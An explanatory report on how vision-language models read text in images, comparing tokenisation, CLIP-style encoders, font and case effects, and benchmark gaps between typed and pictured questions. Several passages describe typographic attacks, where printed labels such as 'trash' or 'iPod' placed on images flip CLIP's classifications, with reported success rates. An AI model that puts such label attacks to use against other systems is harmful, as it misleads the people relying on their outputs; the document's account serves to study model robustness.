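# Robustness of vision-language models to font, rendering and letter-case variation in text

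## How vision-language models take in text

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs on screenshots, scanned forms, street signs and photographed pages, so much of the text these models handle arrives as an image. The same sentence can appear in a thin italic or a heavy slab serif, in grey on white or white on black, in capitals or lowercase, and a human reader still recognizes the same words. Robustness to font, rendering and letter case is the degree to which a model does too. The term covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

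A VLM can receive a word as typed text or as part of an image. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven VLMs in both forms. They describe separate pathways for the two, with the model compressing the image into visual tokens before combining them with the typed text.

### Typed text

A language model receives typed text as numbers rather than letters. Before the model runs, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model looks up one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token number, and all later computation starts from those vectors. Letter case affects this process, but font, size and colour do not, because a typed string doesn't contain them.

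OpenAI's help page for developers, *Understanding and counting tokens*, notes that an encoding can represent "red" and "Red" differently. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) examined cl100k, an OpenAI vocabulary from 2022, and found that it holds 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as single tokens. These words have an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 of them have all six combinations of case (lower, title or upper) and leading space (with or without). Each form has its own vector, which training adjusts from that form's own occurrences. At the start of training, the vector for "THE" is no closer to the vector for "the" than to any other, so the model has to learn the connection from the contexts in which the two appear.

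Many words that are a single token in lower case are split into several tokens in capitals. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) lists the splits for several model families. In all five tokenisers below, "running" and "Running" take one token each, and "RuNnInG" takes five. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL accept images as well as text.

| Tokeniser | RUNNING | unbelievably | UNBELIEVABLY |
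|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | RUN, NING | un, belie, vably | UN, BEL, IE, V, AB, LY |
| Mistral | R, UN, NING | un, bel, iev, ably | UN, B, EL, I, EV, AB, LY |
| Gemma 2 | RUNNING | un, bel, iev, ably | UN, BEL, IEV, AB, LY |
| Gemma 4 | RUN, NING | un, bel, iev, ably | UN, BEL, IE, V, AB, LY |
| Qwen3-VL | RUN, NING | un, belie, vably | UN, BEL, IE, V, AB, LY |

Changing the case of a whole prompt increases its length only modestly. Dillitzer and colleagues found that all capitals added 7.74%, or about 16 tokens, to texts that averaged 202 tokens in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The tokens themselves change much more than their number does. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives the example of one short sentence split by Gemma 2's tokeniser in ordinary and in jumbled case. The ordinary version becomes 10 token IDs and the jumbled version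 14, and they share only five: a start marker, two punctuation marks and two short words.

A tokeniser can instead encode case separately from spelling. In a scheme that Land and Meister tested, "Ash" becomes a title-case code followed by "ash", and "ASH" becomes an upper-case code followed by "ash", so all three forms can share an entry. Mixed-case text such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" is left unchanged. They based the scheme on reverse-engineering of the tokeniser in Anthropic's Claude models and on examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). When they trained small English language models with these codes and explicit word-boundary markers, prediction improved by a little under one per cent compared with the standard convention. Duplicate entries therefore seem to worsen prediction slightly, which suggests that ordinary training already teaches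 a model most of what the forms share.

### Text in an image

The other route begins with a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors. Vision encoders work on pixels and accept no text tokens (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026, *Reading Between the Layers*), so a word must appear in an image before the encoder can process it. Most current encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, converts the pixels of each patch into a vector, and adds a code for the patch's position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which every patch can draw on information from the others.

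How much text a patch holds depends on its size relative to the letters. A square image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for these encoders, divides into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches if each patch is 14 pixels wide. In small type, with letters about 5 pixels wide and 10 high, one patch can hold two or three letters. A headline capital 140 pixels high and 98 wide covers about 70 patches, and any one of them may contain only part of a stem or curve. The grid's position is fixed regardless of where the letters fall, so shifting a line of small type 7 pixels to the right changes which letter parts each patch holds. Doubling the image width to 448 pixels gives the same picture 1,024 patches, and each letter covers four times the area.

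The typed word "unbelievably" is always the same three tokens in Qwen3-VL. In an image, the same word may fall within a handful of patches or spread over a hundred. Each patch vector combines the shape of the letters with their identity, so any separation of the two has to happen inside the network.

### Contrastive training and classification

Much of the research on text in images concerns CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021, and models that other groups trained in the same way. One encoder takes images and the other captions, and each produces a single vector per input. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They used a contrastive objective, which trains the encoders to produce similar vectors for matching images and captions and dissimilar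 vectors for mismatched ones.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, because they differ only in length.

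Training proceeds in batches of *N* image–caption pairs. The encoders produce *N* image vectors *x* and *N* caption vectors *y*, and the program computes the cosine for all *N* × *N* combinations, of which *N* are real pairs. For image *i* the loss is

−log [ exp(*s* cos(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)) / Σⱼ exp(*s* cos(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. A second loss does the same for the right image given each caption, and training lowers the average of the two losses. The multiplier *s*, which training also adjusts, is needed because cosines range only from −1 to 1. With *s* = 1 and the batches of 32,768 pairs that Radford and colleagues used, even a cosine of 1 for the right caption and 0 for all others would give the right caption a probability below 0.01%. With their starting value of about 14 for *s*, the same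 cosines give 98%.

The trained pair can classify images without further training. The user writes a caption for every category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns the captions into vectors. The predicted category is the one whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a conventional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network was trained on. The wording of the captions affects accuracy. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) reports that one of the smaller CLIP models scores 63.36% on ImageNet with tuned caption wording and 56.72% without.

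CLIP can read text in images, although it was never explicitly trained to. Karki and colleagues cite a likely reason from earlier work by Lin and colleagues, which found that roughly half of the training images contain text and that most of those have captions that repeat it. An encoder that recognises the words in an image can therefore match it to the right caption more easily. The loss has no term that directly rewards or penalises encoding the appearance of the letters. Captions seldom name a typeface, so there is usually little benefit in encoding it, but some mention neon signs or handwriting, and encoding style would help match those captions to their images.

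CLIP discards letter case in captions. Radford and colleagues state that the text encoder works on a "lower-cased" encoding with a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. In a copy of the tokeniser's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the function that encodes a string converts it to lower case before splitting it. The captions "STOP", "Stop" and "stop" therefore produce identical vectors. Not every model of CLIP's type does this. The documentation of onedl-mmsegmentation, an image-segmentation library, includes a wrapper for other tokenisers that deliberately omits the step, with a comment that lower-casing would make the model more robust but less sensitive to nuance. Lower-casing also applies only to typed captions, so CLIP's image encoder still receives the capitals on a stop sign in a photograph.

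### From the encoder to the language model

CLIP by itself can only compare images with text, so to build a system that answers questions about an image, developers join a vision encoder to a language model. According to Sun and colleagues, the six open models in their study all use a vision transformer to convert the image into visual tokens, which go into a language model that writes its answer one token at a time. A visual token is a vector that represents part of the image, usually one patch or a few neighbouring ones. A small connecting network normally converts the encoder's vectors to the size of the language model's own token vectors. The language model then processes visual and text tokens in one sequence.

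VLMs that take their image encoder from CLIP usually leave out CLIP's text encoder, along with its lower-casing. The language model's own tokeniser processes the typed part of a question and usually distinguishes capitals from lower-case letters. Letter case can therefore affect a VLM through both the prompt and the image, by quite different mechanisms. A few designs remove the difference between these routes. For example, *CLIPPO* (2022) describes a model that takes all its text as rendered pixels and has no tokeniser.

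### What can vary while the words stay the same

Rendering means drawing a string as an image, and whoever does it has to settle a number of things that the string leaves open:

- font family, from plain sans serif to handwriting
- weight (light to bold) and slant (upright or italic)
- size of the letters
- colour, and the contrast between letters and background
- resolution, meaning how many pixels the whole image has
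- layout: line breaks, spacing, alignment, position on the page
- letter case, the only item that typed text has too

Sun and colleagues drew black text on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels, then tried a monospaced font and a handwriting font, inverted the colours, and scaled the resolution. Karki and colleagues drew words on 224-pixel squares in varied fonts, sizes and layouts.

These properties are hard to change one at a time. Larger type on a canvas of fixed size moves the line breaks. Bold letters are usually wider. Capitals are wider still, and they lack the ascenders and descenders that give lower-case words their outline. Lower resolution shrinks every letter in pixels, as a smaller font size does, but it also leaves fewer patches for the whole page. An experiment that reports an effect of "font" may partly have measured the effect of pixels per letter, unless its designers held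 that number constant.

### Three meanings of robustness

In the plainest sense, a robust model reads the words correctly in every rendering. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words in the model's transcript divided by the number of words in the original. Reading in this sense does not require understanding. Literacy researchers separate decoding, the recognition of written symbols, from comprehension, and Karki and colleagues apply the distinction to vision encoders. Materzyńska and colleagues tested decoding almost by itself by rendering 20,000 random letter strings as images and having CLIP match each image to the right typed string out of the 20,000. CLIP matched 61.77% of them correctly, compared with 76.38% for real words, although it had probably never seen the random strings before.

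A second sense is that the model gives the same answer whatever the text looks like. For *n* questions, each shown in several renderings, the consistency is

*C* = (number of questions with the same answer in every rendering) / *n*

A model that answers "B" to every question has a consistency of 1, however many it gets wrong. Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in each of two fonts. If it got only 40 right in both fonts, with 30 right in the first alone and another 30 in the second alone, then 60 answers changed. But if accuracy differs by 20 points between two fonts, at least 20% of the answers must have changed. Studies that use different measures can therefore seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that font affects accuracy, while an earlier study by Sprang and colleagues found that it had no effect on the agreement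 between answers to typed and to pictured text. Sun and colleagues suspect that the choice of measure explains the disagreement.

In the third sense, different renderings of a word produce the same vectors inside the model. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the vectors at some layer for two renderings, the measure is cos(*h*₁, *h*₂), averaged over many words. This value needs a baseline, because the vectors in a network may all point in roughly similar directions. One useful baseline is a different word in the same font. If "horse" in a plain font lies closer to "house" in that font than to "horse" in a script font, the vectors at that layer depend more on the look of the letters than on the word. Karki and colleagues use a related control, testing whether a photograph of a horse lies closer to the rendered word "horse" than to "house".

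This is the most demanding of the three. If the language model received identical vectors, its answers would be identical too, apart from any randomness in how it picks its words. Different vectors can also lead to the same answers, since a later layer can ignore a difference that an earlier one preserves. In typed text, Dillitzer and colleagues measured a cosine of only 0.496 between words in capitals and the same words in their usual case, though the model's accuracy with those capitals was no lower. A high cosine doesn't prove that the style is gone, because two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 still differ, and a small classifier may be able to use that difference to tell the fonts apart.

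All of these measures rest on the assumption that the model should attend to the words in the image, which is sometimes false. A typographic attack places misleading words in an image so that a model bases its output on them instead of the rest of the scene. Materzyńska and colleagues recount the standard example, in which attaching a sheet of paper reading "iPad" to an apple shifts the network's prediction from the fruit towards the label.

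## Three views of what models do with the look of text

Research on text in images suggests three accounts of what happens to font, colour and letter case inside a model. The normalisation view is that the model largely discards them as it extracts the meaning of the words. The retention view is that the model keeps them and they affect its answers. The familiarity view is that failures come from renderings that are hard to read or rare in training, and that better data or clearer rendering reduces them. This report uses these names to sort the evidence. Researchers have not divided themselves into these groups, and some studies support more than one view.

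A simplified formula shows where the views differ. Suppose the encoder's vector for a word *w* in font *f* is a sum of two parts:

*h*(*w*, *f*) = *m*(*w*) + *s*(*f*)

Here *m* stands for the word and *s* for its look. On the normalisation view, *s* is close to zero by the last layers. On the retention view, *s* is substantial and the computation that produces the answer depends on it. On the familiarity view, models read a font badly because *m* is weak or belongs to another word. Real networks may not separate the two so cleanly, although Materzyńska and colleagues did separate CLIP's spelling ability from its processing of natural images. All three views can also be partly right, since a model could discard the look of common fonts, keep that of decorative ones and misread a few rare ones.

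### The normalisation view

The idea that CLIP turns different appearances into one concept comes from a study of single neurons. A neuron here is one number in a layer's output, which rises when the image contains certain things. In 2005, neuroscientists described human brain cells that respond to one person, such as Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and the person's written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the same pattern in the image encoders of four CLIP models. For each neuron, they collected the images that raised it most, generated new images to raise it further, and made images of English words to see which had the strongest effect.

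Goh and colleagues describe a neuron in a mid-sized CLIP model that responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. Another CLIP neuron responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the same layer and judged 76% to have one interpretable theme and 18% to combine several unrelated ones.

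They also checked how selective a "Donald Trump" neuron was by gathering about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorting them by hand into categories. Over 90% of the images that raised its activation by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron also responds to his slogans on hats.

If a written word and a photograph activate the same neurons, a label should be able to override the object it is attached to. Goh and colleagues tested this by putting handwritten labels on household objects, and the labels often changed the model's classification. Gizmodo reported that when they labelled an apple "iPod", the model was more confident that it was an iPod than it had been that it was an apple.

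OpenAI then tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a program to print a word at eight fixed positions on each one, which changed about 7 to 8% of the pixels. An attack succeeded if the target category became the model's top prediction and hadn't been before. "Trash" made the model label 95.4% of the images as waste containers, "shark" made it label 62.2% as great white sharks, and "meow" made it label 46.5% as Siamese cats. A string of dollar signs made it label 36.4% as piggy banks, which OpenAI attributed to a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

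The word "meow" is not part of the category name "Siamese cat", so matching the letters to the label can't explain the "meow" result. The classifier was also linear and was trained on photographs without the category names. To produce this result, the word must affect the encoder's output in a similar way to a cat. The evidence for such an effect is weaker for "trash" and the dollar signs, because photographs of bins and piggy banks may include such writing.

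These experiments varied the lettering very little. The handwritten labels differ a good deal from the printed words, but the automated test used a single font. In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues (2024) rendered sentences from film reviews in 12 fonts, including monospaced, handwritten and decorative ones. For each font, they trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal vectors, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then tested every probe on every font and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. Guessing gives about 0.5.

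On one dataset with one of their two CLIP models, Vennam and colleagues found that a probe trained on Roboto, a plain sans serif, scored 0.78 on Roboto, 0.77 on Times New Roman, 0.75 on the decorative Kenia and 0.69 on the handwritten Cedarville. As a control, they replaced each letter with the one nine places later in the alphabet, which keeps the letter patterns but destroys the meaning. Probes trained on this text scored about 0.6 at best and fell to chance on other fonts. The probes for ordinary text therefore seem to rely on meaning, and much of that meaning is encoded the same way regardless of font.

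This is probably the best single argument for normalisation, but it doesn't show that the font has gone. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. With weights *a* and a constant *b*, the formula gives

*a* · *h*(*w*, *f*) + *b* = *a* · *m*(*w*) + *a* · *s*(*f*) + *b*

If *a* · *s*(*f*) is about the same for every font, the probe works equally well on all of them, even if *s*(*f*) is large. Another probe with different weights might identify the font from the same vectors.

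### The retention view

One reason to think models retain the look of text is that a vision encoder processes writing with the same layers it uses for fur, brick and sky, where appearance usually matters. The style of lettering can also help the encoder match an image to its caption, even when the caption never mentions the lettering. For example, dripping red capitals on a poster suggest a horror film, and copperplate script suggests a wedding.

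The language model receives vectors that may mix a word with its appearance. During training it answered questions about posters, menus and invitations, where lettering and subject go together, so training did little to teach it that lettering is irrelevant. On this view, a model that transcribes text perfectly may still give answers that vary with the font. If a user shows it the word "snake" and asks what snakes are like, for example, its description could differ somewhat between a brush font and Arial.

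*Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions* argues along these lines.

The 2026 paper assumes that a robust model must ignore text style whenever it is irrelevant, and reports that models' descriptions vary with style even when they identify the word correctly. Karki and colleagues cite two earlier studies that are consistent with this finding. Wang and Ma found that early layers process text as visual texture, and Lemesle and colleagues found that the form of a word dominates over its visual meaning.

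The neuron study also offers some support. Goh and colleagues found a handful of "typographic" neurons in CLIP's late layers, such as one that responds to words ending in "-ing". These neurons preserve spelling more than look, since the "-ing" neuron also responds to different font sizes and to rotated text. They found a clearer trace of appearance when they compared images of single words, all in black on white. Two different words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98. After they subtracted the average vector of 10,000 such images, close variants of the same two words had a cosine similarity of 0.52. Most of the raw similarity came from visual features the images shared.

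Traces like these may not affect a model's answers, so supporting the retention view requires evidence from answers as well as vectors. Users also sometimes want a model to retain the look of text, since it could not otherwise tell them which clause of a contract is in bold.

### The familiarity view

If models learn to read from examples, they should best read the kinds of text those examples contained. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of CLIP's reading ability in LAION-2B, a public collection of image–caption pairs from the web. They ran text-detection software on 1.99 billion images and found text in 54.6% of them. In about 61% of the images with text, the caption repeated at least one detected word exactly. Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near-matches to allow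 for detection errors.

The way LAION-2B was filtered inflates these counts. Its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with low similarity, and CLIP gives higher scores to images that contain their own captions. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text, the average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.326. Their 2023 preprint also covers CC12M, which was not filtered with CLIP. There, 37% of images contained text and 6% of caption words appeared exactly in the image, so repetition is common on the web even without the filter, though less so than in LAION-2B.

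They then trained new models on selected subsets of 3 million pairs. One was a small CLIP, and the other was BLIP, which can answer questions about images.

| Training images | CLIP, ImageNet accuracy | BLIP, questions about text in images (TextVQA) | BLIP, general questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.1% | 15.4% | 71.1% |
| No detected text | 16.2% | 13.7% | 71.2% |
| Text in every image | 5.2% | 19.1% | 68.9% |

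More text in the training images improved reading and worsened object recognition. Most of the drop in recognition came from captions that repeated the text in the image. When every image contained text but no caption repeated it, Lin and colleagues got 13.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as with the random sample. When every caption word appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.3%. A model trained this way can match images to captions by reading alone, without learning what objects look like.

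In a larger test of the same idea, reported in the preprint, Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 107 million image-caption pairs after removing every image with detected text. The average similarity between a rendered word and its typed form was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model. OpenAI used nearly four times as many pairs, but quantity alone doesn't explain the difference, since a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs reached 0.268. Karki and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues later compared CLIP with DINO, an encoder trained on images without captions, and attributed a substantial part of CLIP's advantage in reading to text-rich training data.

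None of this tests fonts directly. Lin and colleagues rendered their test words in one fixed font with four colour combinations, so the claim that models fail on rare fonts is an inference from the claim that they learn reading from data. In their tests, CLIP scored slightly higher on rare words than on common ones, which goes against a simple version of this inference.

In the font experiment by Vennam and colleagues, a probe trained on Roboto scored only 0.64 on Grey Qo, a calligraphic script. A probe trained on Grey Qo itself scored 0.65, and the two scores were within 0.01 of each other for both models and both datasets. The encoder seems to have extracted less of the meaning from text in Grey Qo. If it had instead represented the meaning differently in this font, as the retention view might suggest, the probe trained on Grey Qo would probably have done clearly better. *VISTA-Bench* (2026)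 found something comparable in complete VLMs. Clearer renderings greatly reduced the loss from presenting text as an image in many models, though several still had a large loss.

### What each view predicts

Answer accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between the views. Sun and colleagues found that font affects accuracy. This fits the retention view if the models read the words correctly in every font, and the familiarity view if they misread words in the fonts where accuracy is lower. Experiments therefore need to measure transcription as well as answers. "Legible" is also ambiguous, because a font that people read easily may still be rare in a model's training data.

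Asking a model to name the font tests more directly whether it retains the look of the text. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tests models on font family, size, style and colour. A correct answer rules out complete normalisation, but a wrong one proves less, because the vectors may contain the information even if the model has never learned the names. For probes, the informative comparison is between two fonts that the encoder reads equally well, because the familiarity view predicts no loss there and the retention view allows one. For attacks, the retention view predicts that lettering matters even among words that the model transcribes perfectly.

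| Test | Normalisation view | Retention view | Familiarity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a legible change of font | Stays the same, and few individual answers change | Answers change even where the transcription is correct | Falls only for rare or hard-to-read fonts, along with transcription |
| Naming the font | Poor, and probes on late layers do poorly too | Possible from the vectors, though the model may lack the names | Good for fonts that training data label, and improves with labelled examples |
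| Probe trained on one font and tested on another | Works equally well on both | Loses accuracy even between equally well-read fonts | Loses accuracy only on badly read fonts, where a probe trained on that font also does poorly |
| Change of letter case | No effect on answers | Capitals change answers, for instance by acting as emphasis | Ordinary capitals do little harm, and jumbled case does more |
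| Typographic attack in different lettering | Equally successful in any legible lettering | Success varies even among words that the model reads correctly | Success rises and falls with how well the model reads the lettering |

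## How font, size and resolution change accuracy

On the normalisation view, a model's accuracy should stay the same when only the look of the text changes. Testing this takes some care, because putting text into an image can lower accuracy whatever the font. Sun and colleagues measured both effects. They tested GPT-5.2 and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions:

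- MMLU, 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects
- ARC, 1,172 school science questions
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- GSM8K, 1,319 school arithmetic problems told as short stories
- HumanEval, 164 programming tasks
- QASPER, questions about scientific papers
- SQuAD v2, 100 questions about Wikipedia passages

They drew the first five sets as images themselves. For the other two they used real pages, from PDFs of papers and screenshots of Wikipedia. The models answered in five input modes:

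- typed text only
- an image of the whole question, including the instruction
- an image of the question with a typed instruction
- the same image with a typed request to transcribe it and then solve the problem, all in one response
- the same image in two steps, where the model transcribes it first and then receives its own transcript as typed text

Researchers call the difference in accuracy between typed text and text shown as an image the modality gap. On MMLU and GPQA, most of the models lost fewer than 9 points when the whole question was an image, and a few gained slightly. InternVL3-8B was the exception and lost 26 points on MMLU. The largest gap was on GSM8K.

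### The gap on arithmetic problems

These are the GSM8K scores in four of the five modes, in per cent:

| Model | Typed text | Image only | Image, typed instruction | Own transcript, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 | 96.51 | 85.14 | 68.16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 | 42.53 | 49.51 | 87.87 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.30 | 95.22 | 94.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 8.11 | 4.93 | 55.12 |
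| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48 | 24.79 | 20.24 | 20.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 | 94.92 | 4.47 | 96.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 30.71 | 39.58 | 94.77 |

InternVL3-8B solved 1,029 of the 1,319 problems as typed text and 561 as images. When it worked from its own transcripts of the images, it solved 1,159. A transcript with a wrong number seldom leads to the right answer, so about 88% of the transcripts must have been good enough to solve the problem. Misreading can therefore explain failures on at most about 12% of the problems, but the model failed on 57% of the images. On at least 45% of the problems, it gave a wrong answer to an image that it could transcribe well enough to solve.

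This argument has a gap, because a model may read more carefully when asked to transcribe a problem than when asked to solve it. The other scores still make misreading an unlikely explanation. InternVL3-8B scored 10 points higher from its transcripts than from the typed problems, and better reading can't explain that, because a transcript can't contain more information than the original text. Some difference in the prompts probably explains the gain. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.92% of the problems when the instruction was in the image and 4.47% when the instruction was typed, although the picture of the problem was otherwise the same.

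GPT-5.2 solved nine more problems on this task as images than as typed text. It did much worse when working from its own transcripts (68.16%), the reverse of InternVL3-8B's pattern. Since it solved nearly all the problems directly from the images, that drop must come from the two-step procedure and is little evidence of how well it reads images.

Across all models and question sets, the word error rate of the transcripts correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.238), accounting for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Word error rate is a coarse measure because a single wrong digit ruins an arithmetic problem but barely changes the rate.

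### Shorter reasoning on image input

Sun and colleagues think the models reason less when the question is given as an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for questions in images. Pixtral-12B's averaged 115 and 23.

In one of their examples, a hiker on a 12-mile trail covers 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and the model must work out how fast she has to walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour overall. Given the problem as text, Qwen3-VL-8B calculated that the whole trail should take 3 hours, which left 1 hour for the last 6 miles, and reached the correct answer of 6. It wrote only "12" when given the problem as an image.

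They also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type of error. GPT-5.2 proposed the labels, and human annotators reviewed every change to the classification scheme. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on typed text and 16.7% of those on images. The shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed, so they conclude that image input leaves the models' knowledge and logic intact.

Two problems weaken this part of the evidence. The figures are shares of the errors, so if a model makes more errors on images, a constant share means it also makes more factual and reasoning errors. The labelling instructions also had no category for misread text. The nearest category was for misreading the question, and it was marked "Rarely used", so an annotator could easily have labelled a misread digit as a calculation error.

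*Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) provides better support. It used different prompts, which told 15 models to think step by step in every input mode. On GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.6% on typed problems and 81.3% on images. The same model scored about 20% in every column of the table above, so those low scores reflect how it was answering more than its ability to solve the problems. InternVL3-14B, a larger relative of InternVL3-8B, scored 90.6% on typed problems and 92.6% on images.

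The same prompts did not close the gap for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 78.8% to 50.1% and Phi-4 from 75.5% to 53.7%. Both models did slightly better with images than with typed text on another test, a set of 150 newly written puzzles made of simple equations, so they are not worse with pictured text in general. Shorter reasoning seems to explain much of the gap in some models, but the gap in others must have another cause.

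### Retraining models on their own reasoning

If the models can read the images and solve the problems but fail to combine the two skills, a little training should fix it. Sun and colleagues had each model solve about 7,000 typed training problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the model to write each one when given an image of its problem. This is called self-distillation because the model is trained on its own solutions. The training changed only a small set of weights added to the language model and took two to three hours on one processor.

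The gaps between typed and pictured text, in points, shrank as follows:

| Model | Training problems | GSM8K gap, before and after | MMLU gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 62.85 → 1.37 | 7.43 → 2.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | 62.85 → 8.57 | 7.43 → 0.47 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSM8K | 35.48 → 0.16 | 25.90 → 7.16 |
| InternVL3-8B | MMLU | 35.48 → 2.58 | 25.90 → 1.54 |

Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of GSM8K problems from 30.71% to 92.72%. The vision encoder did not change during training, so it gave the language model the same vectors before and after. Those vectors must already have contained the words and numbers, so the encoder losing the text is unlikely to explain the low initial accuracy.

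In a second version of the experiment, Sun and colleagues trained only the vision encoder, and accuracy on images still rose to 85.29%. This may be partly because the model reads the text better, or the retrained encoder may produce vectors that prompt the language model to write out its steps. They acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the possible causes, and each result comes from a single training run. They also don't report the retrained models' accuracy in other fonts, which would show whether retraining reduces sensitivity to rendering.

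*VISTA-Bench* instead attributes the gap mainly to trouble reading, based on a comparison with transcripts from separate programs. On its 1,500 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% with typed text, 52.3% with images, and 56.0% with transcripts from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a model built for reading documents. InternVL3.5-8B scored 59.3% with typed text, 50.2% with images, and 56.9% with the same program's transcripts.

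These results fit either diagnosis. A good transcript corrects any misreading, but it also turns the question back into typed text, which the models reason about at greater length. The model's own transcript is a more informative control because it can't correct the model's misreadings.

### The gap in larger models

Size doesn't reliably remove the gap. These are overall scores on *VISTA-Bench*, in per cent:

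| Model | Typed text | Image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 73.9 | 71.3 | 2.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 71.9 | 58.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 | 0.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.3 | 50.2 | 9.1 |

The largest InternVL3.5 model lost more accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter version, and a model with 7 billion parameters lost the least. Van Sprang and colleagues also found little benefit from scale when they measured how often a model gives the same answer in every input mode. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 did so on 78.4% of questions, and the 78-billion-parameter version on 80.8%.

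GPT-5.2's modality gap differed widely between two tests. On the VISTA-Bench questions that have no accompanying pictures, which come from MMLU, its accuracy fell from 83.2% with typed questions to 70.2% with images of them. Sun and colleagues tested it on all of MMLU and found a fall of only 1.4 points, from 92.33% to 90.93%. The two tests used different samples, prompts and renderings, and may also have allowed different amounts of reasoning, so a single figure for a model's modality gap means little without those details.

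### Which fonts do harm

Sun and colleagues compared four renderings. The default was black Noto Sans Math on white. The others were the same font with inverted colours, DejaVu Sans Mono, which gives every letter the same width, and Priestacy, which imitates handwriting. The choice of rendering changed accuracy by up to 47 points. The handwriting font consistently lowered accuracy the most, while inverted colours and the monospaced font had very little effect.

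The 47-point gap is the largest among many pairs of models and question sets, and Sun and colleagues don't give a table of scores by font, so the typical loss is hard to judge. They attribute the pattern to training data, where monospaced and inverted text are common and handwriting fonts are not. That is plausible, but they didn't count the fonts in any training set. They also don't give transcription scores for the four renderings, so a model could have failed on Priestacy because it misread the letters or because the odd-looking page made it answer with even less reasoning.

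Van Sprang and colleagues reported that font makes no clear difference. They drew each of 1,085 MMLU questions in DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a font they call only "Cursive", at three resolutions. They checked by eye that every font was legible at the lowest resolution. They also had each model transcribe every image, so they could score the correctly transcribed ones separately. On those images, the accuracy of 12 of the 15 models stayed within about 2 points across the three fonts.

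| Model and images scored | DejaVu Sans | Courier New | "Cursive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, all images | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| InternVL3-14B, all images | 82.0% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all images | 82.7% | 76.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly transcribed | 84.3% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5, correctly transcribed | 34.9% | 29.6% | 32.6% |

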